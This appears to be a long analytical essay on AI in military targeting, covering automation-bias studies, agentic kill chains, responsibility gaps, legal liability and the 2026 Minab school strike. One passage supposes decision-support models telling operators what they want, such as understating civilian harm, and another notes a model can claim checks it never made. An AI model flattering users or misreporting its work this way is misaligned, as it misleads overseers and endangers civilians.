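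The reviewer also needs a source that doesn't contain the same errors as the machine's data, as the strike on the Iranian girls' school shows. Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, a Bulgarian report based on American newspapers, traces the outdated data behind the strike to the Defense Intelligence Agency. It cites unnamed people who knew the preliminary findings. Public satellite images showed that the school had been separate from the military site next door since about 2017, so a recent photograph might have helped a reviewer more than extra time with the agency's database.

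### How often people follow bad advice

Automation bias can lead someone to act on a wrong recommendation, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. People can also reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues think this happened when the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner. They write that the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian but the crew rejected the reading. Kreps writes that the system misidentified the aircraft, but also that investigators found the system had worked as designed and the operators had misread ambiguous signals under stress.

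Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their wings and tails, and then had 7 or 10 seconds to classify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. After most answers, they received advice that the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and they could then change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

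People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. A moderate background therefore seems to make people more willing to defer to a machine than little or none. But these rates measure only how often people switched, and switching is right when the advice is correct. Confidence also mattered. Participants who had classified every practice aircraft correctly switched 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25% for those who got them all wrong.

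In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. These percentages include trials where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the researchers estimate that cadets switched to a wrong answer in 8.3% of trials and the comparison group in 18.2%, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

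The cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials, almost the same as the public's 45.1%. These figures probably exaggerate how much either group distrusted the machine. The researchers counted any failure to switch answers as a rejection, and the number of trials suggests that they included people whose first answer agreed with the advice.

Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets match their trust to a system's reliability. But the "extensively tested" adviser was no more likely to be right in the experiment, so the cadets were trusting the description. That is a good habit if the description is accurate, but an army that exaggerates its testing could mislead its more careful officers.

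The results are encouraging about training, but reviewing real targets is probably harder. Participants formed their own opinion before they saw the advice, while an officer with a list of proposed targets sees the machine's answer first. The advice was also wrong about half the time. A system in service would probably be right much more often, and earlier research cited in the cadet study found that people make more of these errors when a machine is consistently accurate. The experiment could not test whether people miss a danger when the machine raises no alarm. The paper presents its results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population and calls for similar tests with experienced officers.

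### Machines that talk like colleagues

How a machine presents its advice may also affect how much people trust it. Johnson (2023), in *Finding AI Faces in the Moon and Armies in the Clouds*, argues that soldiers will tend to treat AI systems as if they had human minds. Psychological research he cites found that people do this more when they know little about how a machine works, badly need to understand what it will do, or feel isolated. All three conditions can apply to a soldier whose life depends on an opaque machine. Designers often encourage the habit because people cooperate more readily with a machine that seems human.

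Johnson expects soldiers to mistake a machine's speed and accuracy for tactical competence. They may then put less effort into shared tasks, such as identifying targets, and feel less responsible for the result.

Suppose one screen shows an officer "launcher, 0.87" and another shows her the sentence "I've compared this with last week's imagery, and I'm confident it's a launcher." The sentence reads as if an analyst had checked twice. But a language model can produce it even if the software made no comparison, so the officer has little reason to rely on it unless she can open the imagery. The number is less persuasive, and seeing it at least reminds her that the model may be wrong.

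A model that adapts its tone to its user creates a further risk. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn in *AI Decision Support Systems* that such systems may give operators the answers they want, for instance by understating the expected harm to civilians when an accurate estimate would complicate the mission. An officer who already wants to strike would then receive output that supports doing so.

The evidence for Johnson's argument is thin. He relies mostly on civilian studies, and he concedes that the evidence linking human-like machines to riskier behaviour and accidents is anecdotal and doesn't justify banning them. The aircraft experiments are also ambiguous. In the nine-country survey, people changed their answers most often for a human analyst with extensive testing and training, but they preferred the AI when the adviser was still in training. Neither experiment tested an AI that talked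 like a person. Researchers could do this cheaply by giving two groups of officers the same recommendations, one as scores and the other as friendly messages, and counting how many errors each group approved.

### The power to refuse

An officer who notices a mistake must also be able to stop the strike. In 2003, two accidents involving American Patriot missile batteries killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute them to both human and machine failures, including an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Operators who follow such a practice may be obeying their organisation, whether or not they trust the machine. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about organisations that tell staff in their procedures to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. In that case, senior officers are to blame, and training operators to be more sceptical won't solve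 the problem.

Some proposed rules could take away the reviewer's chance to refuse altogether. Kreps worries that, given the same information, one allied team might fire at once while another waits for human review. She suggests common thresholds, under which a high-confidence identification could authorise immediate action, a medium-confidence one would require human review and a low-confidence one would require more information. These thresholds would make allies more consistent, but they would also remove human review from high-confidence identifications that are wrong, which are some of the mistakes an army most needs a reviewer to catch.

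Officers can also lose the skills they need to challenge the machine's output. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that staff who repeatedly defer to AI may become worse at making complex assessments themselves. Such a reviewer may have the authority to reject a target but no longer know how to build a case against it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that people carefully review each AI-generated target at every stage, and that the Pentagon require this by extending Directive 3000.09 to decision-support systems. Training alone won't be enough, because automation bias can cause even knowledgeable users to make obvious errors, as Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) conclude in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study that includes Army and Navy air-defence incidents.

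### Choices an agent makes before the approval

A recogniser gives its user an answer she can compare with a picture. An AI agent may have made dozens of choices before she sees anything. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that this makes approval almost meaningless when language-model agents combine intelligence and manage battles. The "kill chain" is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. She identifies four abilities that make agents useful and also take decisions away from people:

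- **Initiative.** An agent that is unsure about a vehicle can send another sensor to look at it. It also determines when the evidence is good enough and when to ask a person.
- **Interpretation.** If a radar puts a vehicle at 45 miles an hour and a camera puts it at 38, the agent works out whether they have seen one vehicle or two.
- **Sub-goals.** An order to keep control of the air over a sector becomes a series of smaller tasks, such as surveillance and interception. The agent can reorder these when a new aircraft appears.
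- **Memory.** The agent may raise its threat rating for a quiet area because it has stored a similar pattern that came before an ambush.

Davidovic starts from the modest standard that human judgement must form part of the explanation of why an army struck one target and not another. That explanation usually lies in the commander's broad aims and in the data about possible targets. If an agent has interpreted the aims and selected the data, the officer's final approval explains very little and is "little more than window-dressing". Davidovic compares the officer to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer has left out the video that proves his alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the missing video explains the mistake.

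She considers other ways for people to stay in control. Developers exercise judgement when they build and test an agent, but she thinks this is too far removed from a particular strike, because the agent can change its plan and draw on new memories. Supervisors could watch the agent work, but no person could follow so many steps in real time. They would need another AI system to monitor it for them, and would then be judging that system's reports.

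Davidovic doesn't claim that armies already work entirely this way. She bases her account mainly on Lattice, battle-management software from the American company Anduril, and says there is no public evidence that a language-model agent runs it. She also accepts that human control can improve the safety of simpler tools, such as software that recognises targets for one-way attack drones.

### Commanders also depend on their staff

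An obvious reply is that commanders have always based decisions on what other people chose to tell them. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes how this went wrong in Afghanistan in 2009, when Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Although he had relied entirely on other people's reports, he immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

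Davidovic's comparison supports this reply, because the police officer who hid the alibi is human. If missing evidence deprives the prosecutor of real judgement, it does so no matter who left it out. By that standard, most commanders in history would have controlled very little, because their staff filtered what they saw. So an agent must differ from a staff officer in some way other than filtering.

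Relying on a machine's output differs from relying on an intelligence officer's, mainly in how easily a commander can question it. He can ask the officer what she left out, why, and how sure she is. A language model will answer too, but its account may not describe how it reached the result. A good officer will also mention something nobody asked about, such as a bus full of children that has just stopped beside the target, because she understands why it matters. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call this tracking the commander's reasons. An AI agent might also report the bus, but the commander has much less experience with such agents, so it is harder for him to predict when one won't.

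An agent's errors can also spread further, as with drones that share one model, because every headquarters that uses the agent may lose the same kind of evidence. Human reports can agree and be wrong too. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome in his case, although he opposes letting machines make lethal decisions in close ground combat.

These differences justify stricter conditions for agents than for staff, but they don't show that human control is impossible. The agent could save everything it rejects, and a second team could examine a random sample. Fixed software could require the agent to show the officer any sign of civilians, however weak. Davidovic doubts that fixed rules help much, since a language model would still interpret them. Yet she also recommends safeguards that no language model interprets, and if those work, people can take back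 some of the initiative she says they have lost. Her argument is convincing when the officer sees only the agent's summary, but weaker when the officer can open the evidence behind it and has time to do so.

She rejects a ban on these agents as unrealistic. She wants better testing, stronger safeguards and limits on how far human judgement can be from the outcome, and she warns armies against relying on human approval where it can't be effective.

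An army could test how well reviewers catch the machine's mistakes. It could mix false targets into their queue, such as a school with an out-of-date military label, and cancel any that they approve. As with the drone's 300 clean trials, reviewers who reject all of 300 independent and realistic false targets probably approve fewer than about 1% of similar ones. If they approve 60, they are missing about a fifth of such mistakes, and the army should give them fewer targets or better information. The queue would also have to include real targets, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

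## Who answers for wrongful harm?

If a reviewer approves a false target, investigators can at least ask her why. Responsibility is harder to assign when a weapon has changed since anyone last examined it, or when dozens of people and programs each contributed a little to a bad strike. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a machine causes wrongful harm and no person can fairly be blamed.

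### Matthias and the learning machine

The term comes from Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, who worked at the University of Kassel's computing centre. People traditionally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. Matthias thinks this breaks down for machines that learn, and his argument goes roughly like this:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if he knows enough to foresee it and has enough control to prevent it.
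2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets both conditions. The maker knows how it works, and the operator decides what to do with it.
3. A learning machine changes its behaviour in response to what it encounters after it leaves the factory. Its makers didn't write the resulting rules and usually can't read them.
4. The operator can't predict its behaviour either, and it may act before he can stop it.
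5. Some of the harm it does therefore has no responsible author.

Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, an option he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, his point is that the less people can control a technology, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for it.

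The argument depends on how much a person has to foresee. The owner of an aggressive dog can't predict which child it will bite, but he is responsible because he knew it might bite someone. Likewise, an engineer may not know which truck a drone will misidentify, but may know that it misidentifies about one in 1,000. Matthias's conclusion follows only where people could not have foreseen even the kind of harm, or roughly how often it would happen. Continual learning could produce such cases, but a static model rarely would, because testers can measure its errors before release. If it fails in a city that nobody tested it for, the person who sent it there usually knew it was untested there, or should have asked.

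### Sparrow's three candidates

Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applied the problem to war. He holds that nobody can fight a war justly unless someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, above all the deaths of civilians. In his view, armies owe this to their enemies as minimal respect, and grieving relatives are entitled to know who made the decision and why. Sparrow accepts that some accidents will leave nobody to blame, but he objects to weapons that would typically have this result.

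In Sparrow's example, an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft is working properly and attacks for reasons of its own, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom a court should try when an AI does it.

He rules out the programmers for two reasons. If they warned the army that the machine might attack the wrong targets, the army took on that risk. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their adult children do.

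Armies would prefer to blame the commander, as they do with artillery, where the officer who gives the order accepts that some shells will miss. Sparrow thinks this works for existing weapons. But if a machine really chose its own targets, he argues, the commander's orders would influence its actions without determining them, and it would be unfair to punish the commander for its choices.

Blaming the machine doesn't work either, because nobody can punish it. Sparrow compares it to a child soldier, who is independent enough that his commander doesn't fully control him but too immature to answer for what he does. He concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to their victims or to the officer who takes the blame.

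The comparison with child soldiers also suggests an answer to Sparrow. Commanders can be responsible for using an agent that nobody should have used. International law makes it a crime to use children under 15 in combat, so a commander who sends a ten-year-old out with a rifle is guilty even if he couldn't predict whom the child would shoot.

Sparrow's example also assumes a machine with something like beliefs, desires and values, which no armed force is known to have. A recognition model that labels surrendering soldiers as fighters has misclassified an image and has no motive. But Sparrow raises another problem that applies to equipment already in service. A fighter pilot may rely on software that turns radar data into icons marked friend or foe. If an icon is wrong, it is unclear how far the pilot is responsible, even though he made the final decision. The same is true of an officer who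 approves targets on a screen.

### Why an intelligent machine can't be punished

A machine might perceive, plan and learn as well as a person and still be impossible to punish. Sparrow imagines docking its wages, restraining it, giving it electric shocks or destroying it. He argues that none of these would be punishment unless the machine suffered in a way that moved people as human suffering does. In his view, if we punished a machine for dropping a bomb and later learned that another machine had dropped it, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged the first one and owed it compensation. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

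The difference is easy to overlook with a language model, because it can write a convincing apology. The model was trained on many human apologies, so its apology is not evidence of remorse.

Punishment also has practical aims, such as deterring crimes and reforming criminals, and an army could pursue similar aims by retraining a model after a wrongful strike. That would be a repair, like adjusting a faulty gun sight. It might well protect other civilians, but it wouldn't give the victims' families anyone who answers for the deaths. Sparrow adds that if engineers did build a machine that could suffer, its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, and armies would lose one of their main reasons for sending machines to fight.

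### Did the commander accept the risk?

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich rejects the gap argument's assumption that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. He argues that a commander has this control because the weapon can't kill anyone unless it is sent, and that by sending it the commander accepts the risks he knows about.

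Suppose testers tell a commander that a drone wrongly attacks one in 1,000 of the harmless vehicles it sees, and he flies it over 2,000 of them in a month. He should expect about two mistaken attacks. If destroying a few rocket launchers doesn't justify that, he is to blame for the deaths even though he didn't choose the victims. Similarly, a driver who takes a car out with bad brakes is responsible if he kills someone, even though he can't control whom he hits. This comparison answers the objection Sparrow would raise, that the commander couldn't control which vehicles the drone attacked.

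Himmelreich's reply works less well when the risk changes without the commander's knowledge. If retraining triples the error rate, the expected number of mistaken attacks rises from the two the commander accepted to six. Much of the responsibility for the additional four belongs to whoever released the update without measuring its errors. The commander may share some of it if he knew the software had changed and didn't ask about it.

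Simpson and Müller, whose defence of some autonomous weapons rests on sharing risk fairly, think responsibility isn't the crucial question. They want regulators to set a tolerable failure rate, as building codes do for bridges. If a weapon fails more often than the standard allows, its maker is to blame. A commander is to blame for using it outside its approved conditions, and a regulator may be to blame for setting a lax standard. If everyone has met a fair standard and the weapon still kills a civilian, the death is a tragedy that nobody could reasonably have been required to prevent.

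This is a good answer for a static weapon if somebody sets the standard. Neither Directive 3000.09 nor the Pentagon's new instruction on software sets a maximum error rate. For a weapon that keeps learning, someone would also have to show that the version that killed the civilian met the standard. The comparison with bridges is also imperfect, because the people who might die on a bridge benefit from it, while villagers under an enemy's drone may get nothing in return for the risk.

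Others think that responsible people exist but are hard to identify, so the gap is practical, not moral. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command already distributes responsibility among many people, and that this solves Sparrow's problem. For example, a general sets the rules, a staff chooses the area, a captain orders the flight and an engineer approves the software. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, an article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, also rejects Sparrow's argument and denies that autonomous weapons are morally problematic in principle.

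Schulzke's view describes real armies better than Sparrow's focus on a lone commander does. But spreading responsibility across many people can leave each with very little of it. If ten people each skipped a small check, each can truthfully say that his own mistake would have been harmless without the other nine. An army can prevent some of this by naming, before an attack, one officer who answers for the whole system. That officer would also need the authority to withdraw it from use.

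### Criminal law

IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* discusses legal scholar Neha Jain's survey of doctrines that might close the responsibility gap. The two main grounds on which courts can hold an individual liable are his own guilt and his responsibility as a commander.

Mistakes are much harder to prosecute than deliberate killings, because the most relevant war crimes require a guilty state of mind. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians, meaning that the attacker knew of a serious risk and went ahead anyway. The International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, and its judges have read this as excluding recklessness. Carelessness isn't enough for a conviction at either court. When an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz in 2015 and killed 42 people, the US military disciplined 16 of its personnel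 but brought no criminal charges, because it concluded that nobody had meant to hit a hospital. A learning weapon makes guilt even harder to prove, since the prosecutor would need evidence of what a particular person knew about a version of the software that may have existed for only a day.

Command responsibility covers superiors who didn't take part in a crime. A commander is guilty if he knew, or should have known, that his forces were committing or about to commit crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a lower standard than actual knowledge, so it could reach a commander who ignored test results, but only if someone under his command committed a crime. A drone can't commit one because it has no guilty mind, so the doctrine applies only if a human subordinate was guilty, for example an operator who knowingly set the drone to fire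 at anything that moved.

Ordinary military discipline covers more conduct. American military law punishes dereliction of duty, which can include simple negligence, so a court-martial could convict an officer who skipped a required test. But the penalty may seem trivial compared with the deaths, and the army whose reputation is at stake decides whether to prosecute.

### Making the state pay

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and victims don't need to show that any individual had a guilty mind. Under the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, to which the United States is a party, a state that breaks the rules may have to pay compensation. This avoids most of the philosophical problem of deciding whether the engineer, the captain or the general is to blame, since they all worked for the same government.

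The act must still have broken the law, though, and an honest and reasonable mistake usually doesn't. Even families with a sound claim may have no court to hear it. The International Court of Justice hears disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and individuals can't bring cases there. In 2012 it ruled that Italy's courts had to respect Germany's immunity even for crimes by German forces in the Second World War. American law blocks most suits against the US government over combat in wartime and over injuries abroad.

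In *War Torts* (2016), the American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed that states pay for certain harm in war without anyone having to prove fault. A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer owes compensation, such as injuring someone with a defective product. Her proposal would suit learning weapons well, because the family would not have to explain how the software changed. It would also give the army a financial reason to test each version, since it would pay for the mistakes.

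A state can pay for harm without a finding of guilt, even when no general rule requires it to. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on the airliner that the Vincennes had shot down, without admitting legal liability. But the families waited nearly eight years, and Iran had to take the case to the International Court of Justice first.

States would have to agree to war torts, and those with the most autonomous weapons would probably pay the most. A rich state might also treat the payments as a running cost. Money alone wouldn't satisfy Sparrow, who thinks relatives are owed the name of the person responsible and that person's reasons. Compensation serves a different purpose from criminal trials, so a government that introduced war torts would still need to investigate individuals.

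### Blaming the nearest person

People may also blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that an operator can similarly absorb blame, protecting the reputation of the technology and the company behind it, even if the operator had little control over what happened. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where critics blamed the operators, although a misleading light on the control panel had made an open valve appear closed.

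The same pattern appeared in Arizona in 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing the road with her bicycle. Federal investigators found that Uber had not designed the software to allow for pedestrians outside crosswalks, and that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. She deserved some blame but had the least influence over the software.

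Elish studied a few well-known accidents, which can't show how often operators take the blame. In one exception, the US Navy disciplined nobody for shooting down the airliner. Still, Elish's finding is a reason for caution about keeping a human in the loop. An officer who has 20 seconds to approve a target and no independent information can do little to protect people from a wrongful strike, but she will be on record as having approved it.

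### A drone attacks a farm truck

Suppose the army's launcher-hunting drone now learns by itself. Overnight it retrains on footage of launchers hidden under blue tarpaulins and comes to associate the tarpaulins with launchers. The next morning the drone flies out of radio contact, finds a farm truck with a blue tarpaulin and kills the three people in it. A company designed the learning process, headquarters approved it, a captain chose the area and a sergeant launched the drone.

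If everybody followed the procedure and nobody had any warning, the sergeant and the captain are largely blameless, because headquarters had told them the drone was reliable. Under Simpson and Müller's approach, headquarters is to blame because it allowed the model to attack people's vehicles before anyone had measured the model's errors, so nobody could know that it met any standard. The company shares the blame if it knew the model might pick up misleading clues and didn't warn the army. The gap in responsibility is smaller than Matthias would expect, since several people could have foreseen mistakes of this kind, even if none of them had thought of tarpaulins.

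A criminal prosecution would probably fail. Nobody intended to kill civilians, and it would be hard to prove that anyone at headquarters knew of a serious risk. Command responsibility wouldn't apply either, because it requires a guilty subordinate. The state may be responsible for failing to take feasible precautions, but the family would probably need its own government to press the claim. If the family sued the company in an American court, the company could raise a defence for contractors that build equipment to approved government specifications and disclose known dangers. Only a war tort would produce a simple result, because the state would have to pay once the family showed that the drone belonged to the army and the truck was civilian.

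Most of the legal routes become usable if there is evidence that the captain knew of the problem, even though the drone does exactly the same thing. In another version of the case, the drone proposed attacks on three farm trucks with tarpaulins the day before, while still in contact. The sergeant rejected them and reported the problem, but the captain flew the drone again without a link. The captain knowingly took a serious risk, so a court that treats recklessness as sufficient might convict him, and a court-martial could certainly charge him with dereliction. If his colonel knew about the report and did nothing, command responsibility could reach the colonel too. The state's breach would also be much easier to prove.

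A careless inquiry might still blame the sergeant, who pressed the button. If the army hadn't kept the report, the sergeant would struggle to dispute the blame.

Cause can be as hard to prove as knowledge. Suppose the drone makes six mistaken attacks in a month, and the approved model would have made only two of them. The chance that the drone's learning caused any given attack is then two in three. That might satisfy a civil court, which usually requires only that a claim be more likely true than not, but it would not satisfy a criminal court, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. However, if the army has kept the drone's images and both versions of the model, engineers can run the approved version on the picture of the truck and see whether it would also have attacked.

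Armies can also fail to hold people to account when no learning weapon is involved. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after analysts mistook an aid worker's car for a bomber's. The Pentagon punished nobody, although people had made every decision.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that independent investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Iranian state media have given higher totals. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, but Admiral Cooper of Central Command said in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. A US official also told the Associated Press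 (2026) that the military had evidence almost at once that the school site had been struck.

The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports that American analysts noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as military. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites CNN's sources as saying that the military's target-development platform also contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored them for the sake of "expediency".

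AI's role is less well established. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that the military used the Maven Smart System in the campaign, and that senior officials said it helped identify top-priority targets and choose weapons. Officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

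An earlier account from March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), cited sources who said that human analysts had failed to notice the changes or add them to the database. The compound had probably been on a list that Central Command compiled over decades. The two accounts are compatible, because staff could have inherited a target that people had chosen and then trusted software to catch the mistake.

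No public evidence establishes that an AI system chose the school, and *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (The New Indian Express) concludes the same. Reports conflict on Claude's role. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times (2026) reported that it does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. Neither claim links Claude to the school. The finding about over-reliance on Maven comes from unnamed officials, and nobody outside the government can check it against the inquiry's report.

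The Pentagon began the inquiry in March and interviewed service members, but delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By October, officials said the report had been nearly complete for months. Sources told Bloomberg that Hegseth's advisers meant to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, but a Pentagon official said the investigation was still under way. The department does not appear to have released the report by early December.

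In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and committed a war crime. According to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, the mission thought American forces had known of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and had acted recklessly, which goes beyond negligence. Donald Trump said in June that nobody had attacked the school on purpose, but even if he is right, a lack of intent would not rebut the finding of recklessness.

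The ignored alerts could matter a great deal because they might show that someone knew of a risk. But a person could read that a file is old without learning that the building is a school, so a prosecutor would need to know exactly what appeared on the screen. The mission's findings also aren't binding, and its "reasonable grounds" standard is much lower than the one a criminal court applies.

Iran says it has begun legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries over the Minab school strike, and that it is considering going to the ICC. This comes from *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), published by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet that relays Iranian state media. State immunity will be a serious obstacle in all five countries. Neither Iran nor the United States has joined the ICC, although Iran could accept its jurisdiction for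 this case. Human Rights Watch (2026) called for the prosecution of anyone responsible for war crimes soon after the strike.

Minab is a poor example of the gap that Matthias described. No public account mentions a machine that had learned something unexpected. Some analysts had noticed the changes years earlier, and their information never reached the people who chose the target. The difficulty is the practical one of finding out who knew what, and who was supposed to check. To settle that, and any part AI played, an inquiry would need:

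- the history of the site's entry in the targeting database, including who last verified it, and the analysts' notes from 2019;
- Maven's logs, showing whether the software proposed, ranked or merely displayed the site, which alerts it produced and who dismissed them;
- any requests to a language model about the site, with its answers and the documents it drew on;
- the images each reviewer saw, the date of those images and how long the reviewer spent on them;
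- the legal advice, the estimate of civilian harm and the orders that set the deadline;
- a copy of the software as it stood that day, so that engineers could run it again on the same data.

A learning weapon would require more records, such as every version of its model, the data used for each update and the sensor images from the attack. It would have to send or store these before it destroyed itself on the target.

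Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Staff could come to assume that the software will catch the next mistake, the habit the inquiry reportedly criticised.

The military holds nearly all of these records. In October, a House defence bill included a provision requiring the Pentagon to give the armed services committee its final report on Minab within 30 days of completing it. The 30 days do not begin as long as the Pentagon says the investigation is continuing.

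## Do speed, jamming and rivalry force militaries toward autonomy?

Investigators can ask who approved a strike only if a person approved it. Some officials and engineers expect that armies will soon have to let machines choose targets, whatever the risks. They point to the speed of modern engagements, jamming, drone fleets too large for their operators to control, and rivals who may delegate first. The April 2026 targeting doctrine forecasts that American forces may need completely autonomous systems because of speed and rivals' progress. Budgets, promotions and contracts also encourage autonomy, although officials seldom cite them.

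### How the pressures work

Faster weapons leave less time for human approval. Suppose a warship's radar detects an anti-ship missile 24 km away. The crew needs 5 seconds to confirm the track, and the ship's interceptor needs 15 seconds to reach the missile. If the missile flies at 300 metres per second, it arrives after 80 seconds, so the crew has a minute to decide whether to fire. At 800 metres per second, it arrives after 30 seconds and the crew has 10 seconds to decide. If six of these faster missiles arrive together, the crew has less than two seconds for each.

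In *Autonomous systems are imminent* (2013), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that keeping a human in the loop limits a machine's novel actions to human speed, which is a serious handicap in a time-sensitive contest such as high-frequency trading. His 2014 slides for Self-Aware Systems, *The Impact of AI and Robotics*, quote a 2010 report in which the US Air Force expected autonomy to bring "significant time-domain operational advantages" over enemies who plan at human speed. Because those advantages are relative, an army that cuts its response time from a minute to ten seconds gives its rival a reason to get down to five.

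The pilot of an ordinary attack drone watches its video and sends commands over a radio link, which jamming can break. As the drone nears the target, it drops behind trees and buildings, the signal weakens, and any jammer on the target becomes more effective. The pilot therefore tends to lose control in the last few hundred metres. Software can finish the attack if the pilot has already marked the target. But if the enemy's jammers reach further, the pilot may lose the link before finding a target, and the software then has to search for one as well.

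In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, a report for the Atlantic Council, Daniels (2026) advises American forces to assume that most future operations will take place with poor connectivity or none. Daniels also warns that the technology is advancing faster than the testing, training and lines of authority that soldiers need to trust it. Four companies supported the report, including the defence contractor Leidos, though the Atlantic Council says it kept control of the content.

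Large drone fleets create a shortage of people. Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Bondar and Mande count three to six people per drone, so an army that wanted 1,000 in the air at once would need 3,000 to 6,000 people. If one supervisor could handle 20 drones, it would need only 50 supervisors. But if each drone needed approval every five minutes, each supervisor would get a request every 15 seconds on average and have very little time to think about it.

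Rivalry makes the pressure toward autonomy harder to resist, because a government can't see what software its rival has installed and tends to plan for the worst. Ukrainian officials have a more immediate reason to want autonomy, because Russia has far more soldiers. CSIS describes taking Ukrainian troops out of direct combat as an "existential necessity" for their army.

### A command for autonomous warfare

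Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. He wants a four-star officer to lead it and to have "service-like authorities", which would mean control over people, money and purchasing as well as operations. The command did not yet exist and needed Congress's approval, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress*. A Senate committee had backed such a command in a defence bill that was still pending.

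The Pentagon is preparing for the Autonomous Warfare Command anyway through a one-year effort called Project Agincourt. A memo of 30 November, obtained by Vincent, sets a deadline of 1 October 2027 for initial operations. It also required orders on robotics career fields by 4 December and a nominee for commander by 7 January. If Congress doesn't pass the legislation, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each armed service will also set up a component command.

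These arrangements give people reasons to field autonomous systems. Officers in the new career fields will presumably be promoted for fielding and using them, and it is hard to see who would be promoted for showing that a decision should stay with a person. Project Agincourt will also move money closer to front-line units and test systems in exercises and, when possible, in combat, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). A unit with its own budget can quickly buy what works but is less likely than a central office to pay for months of trials.

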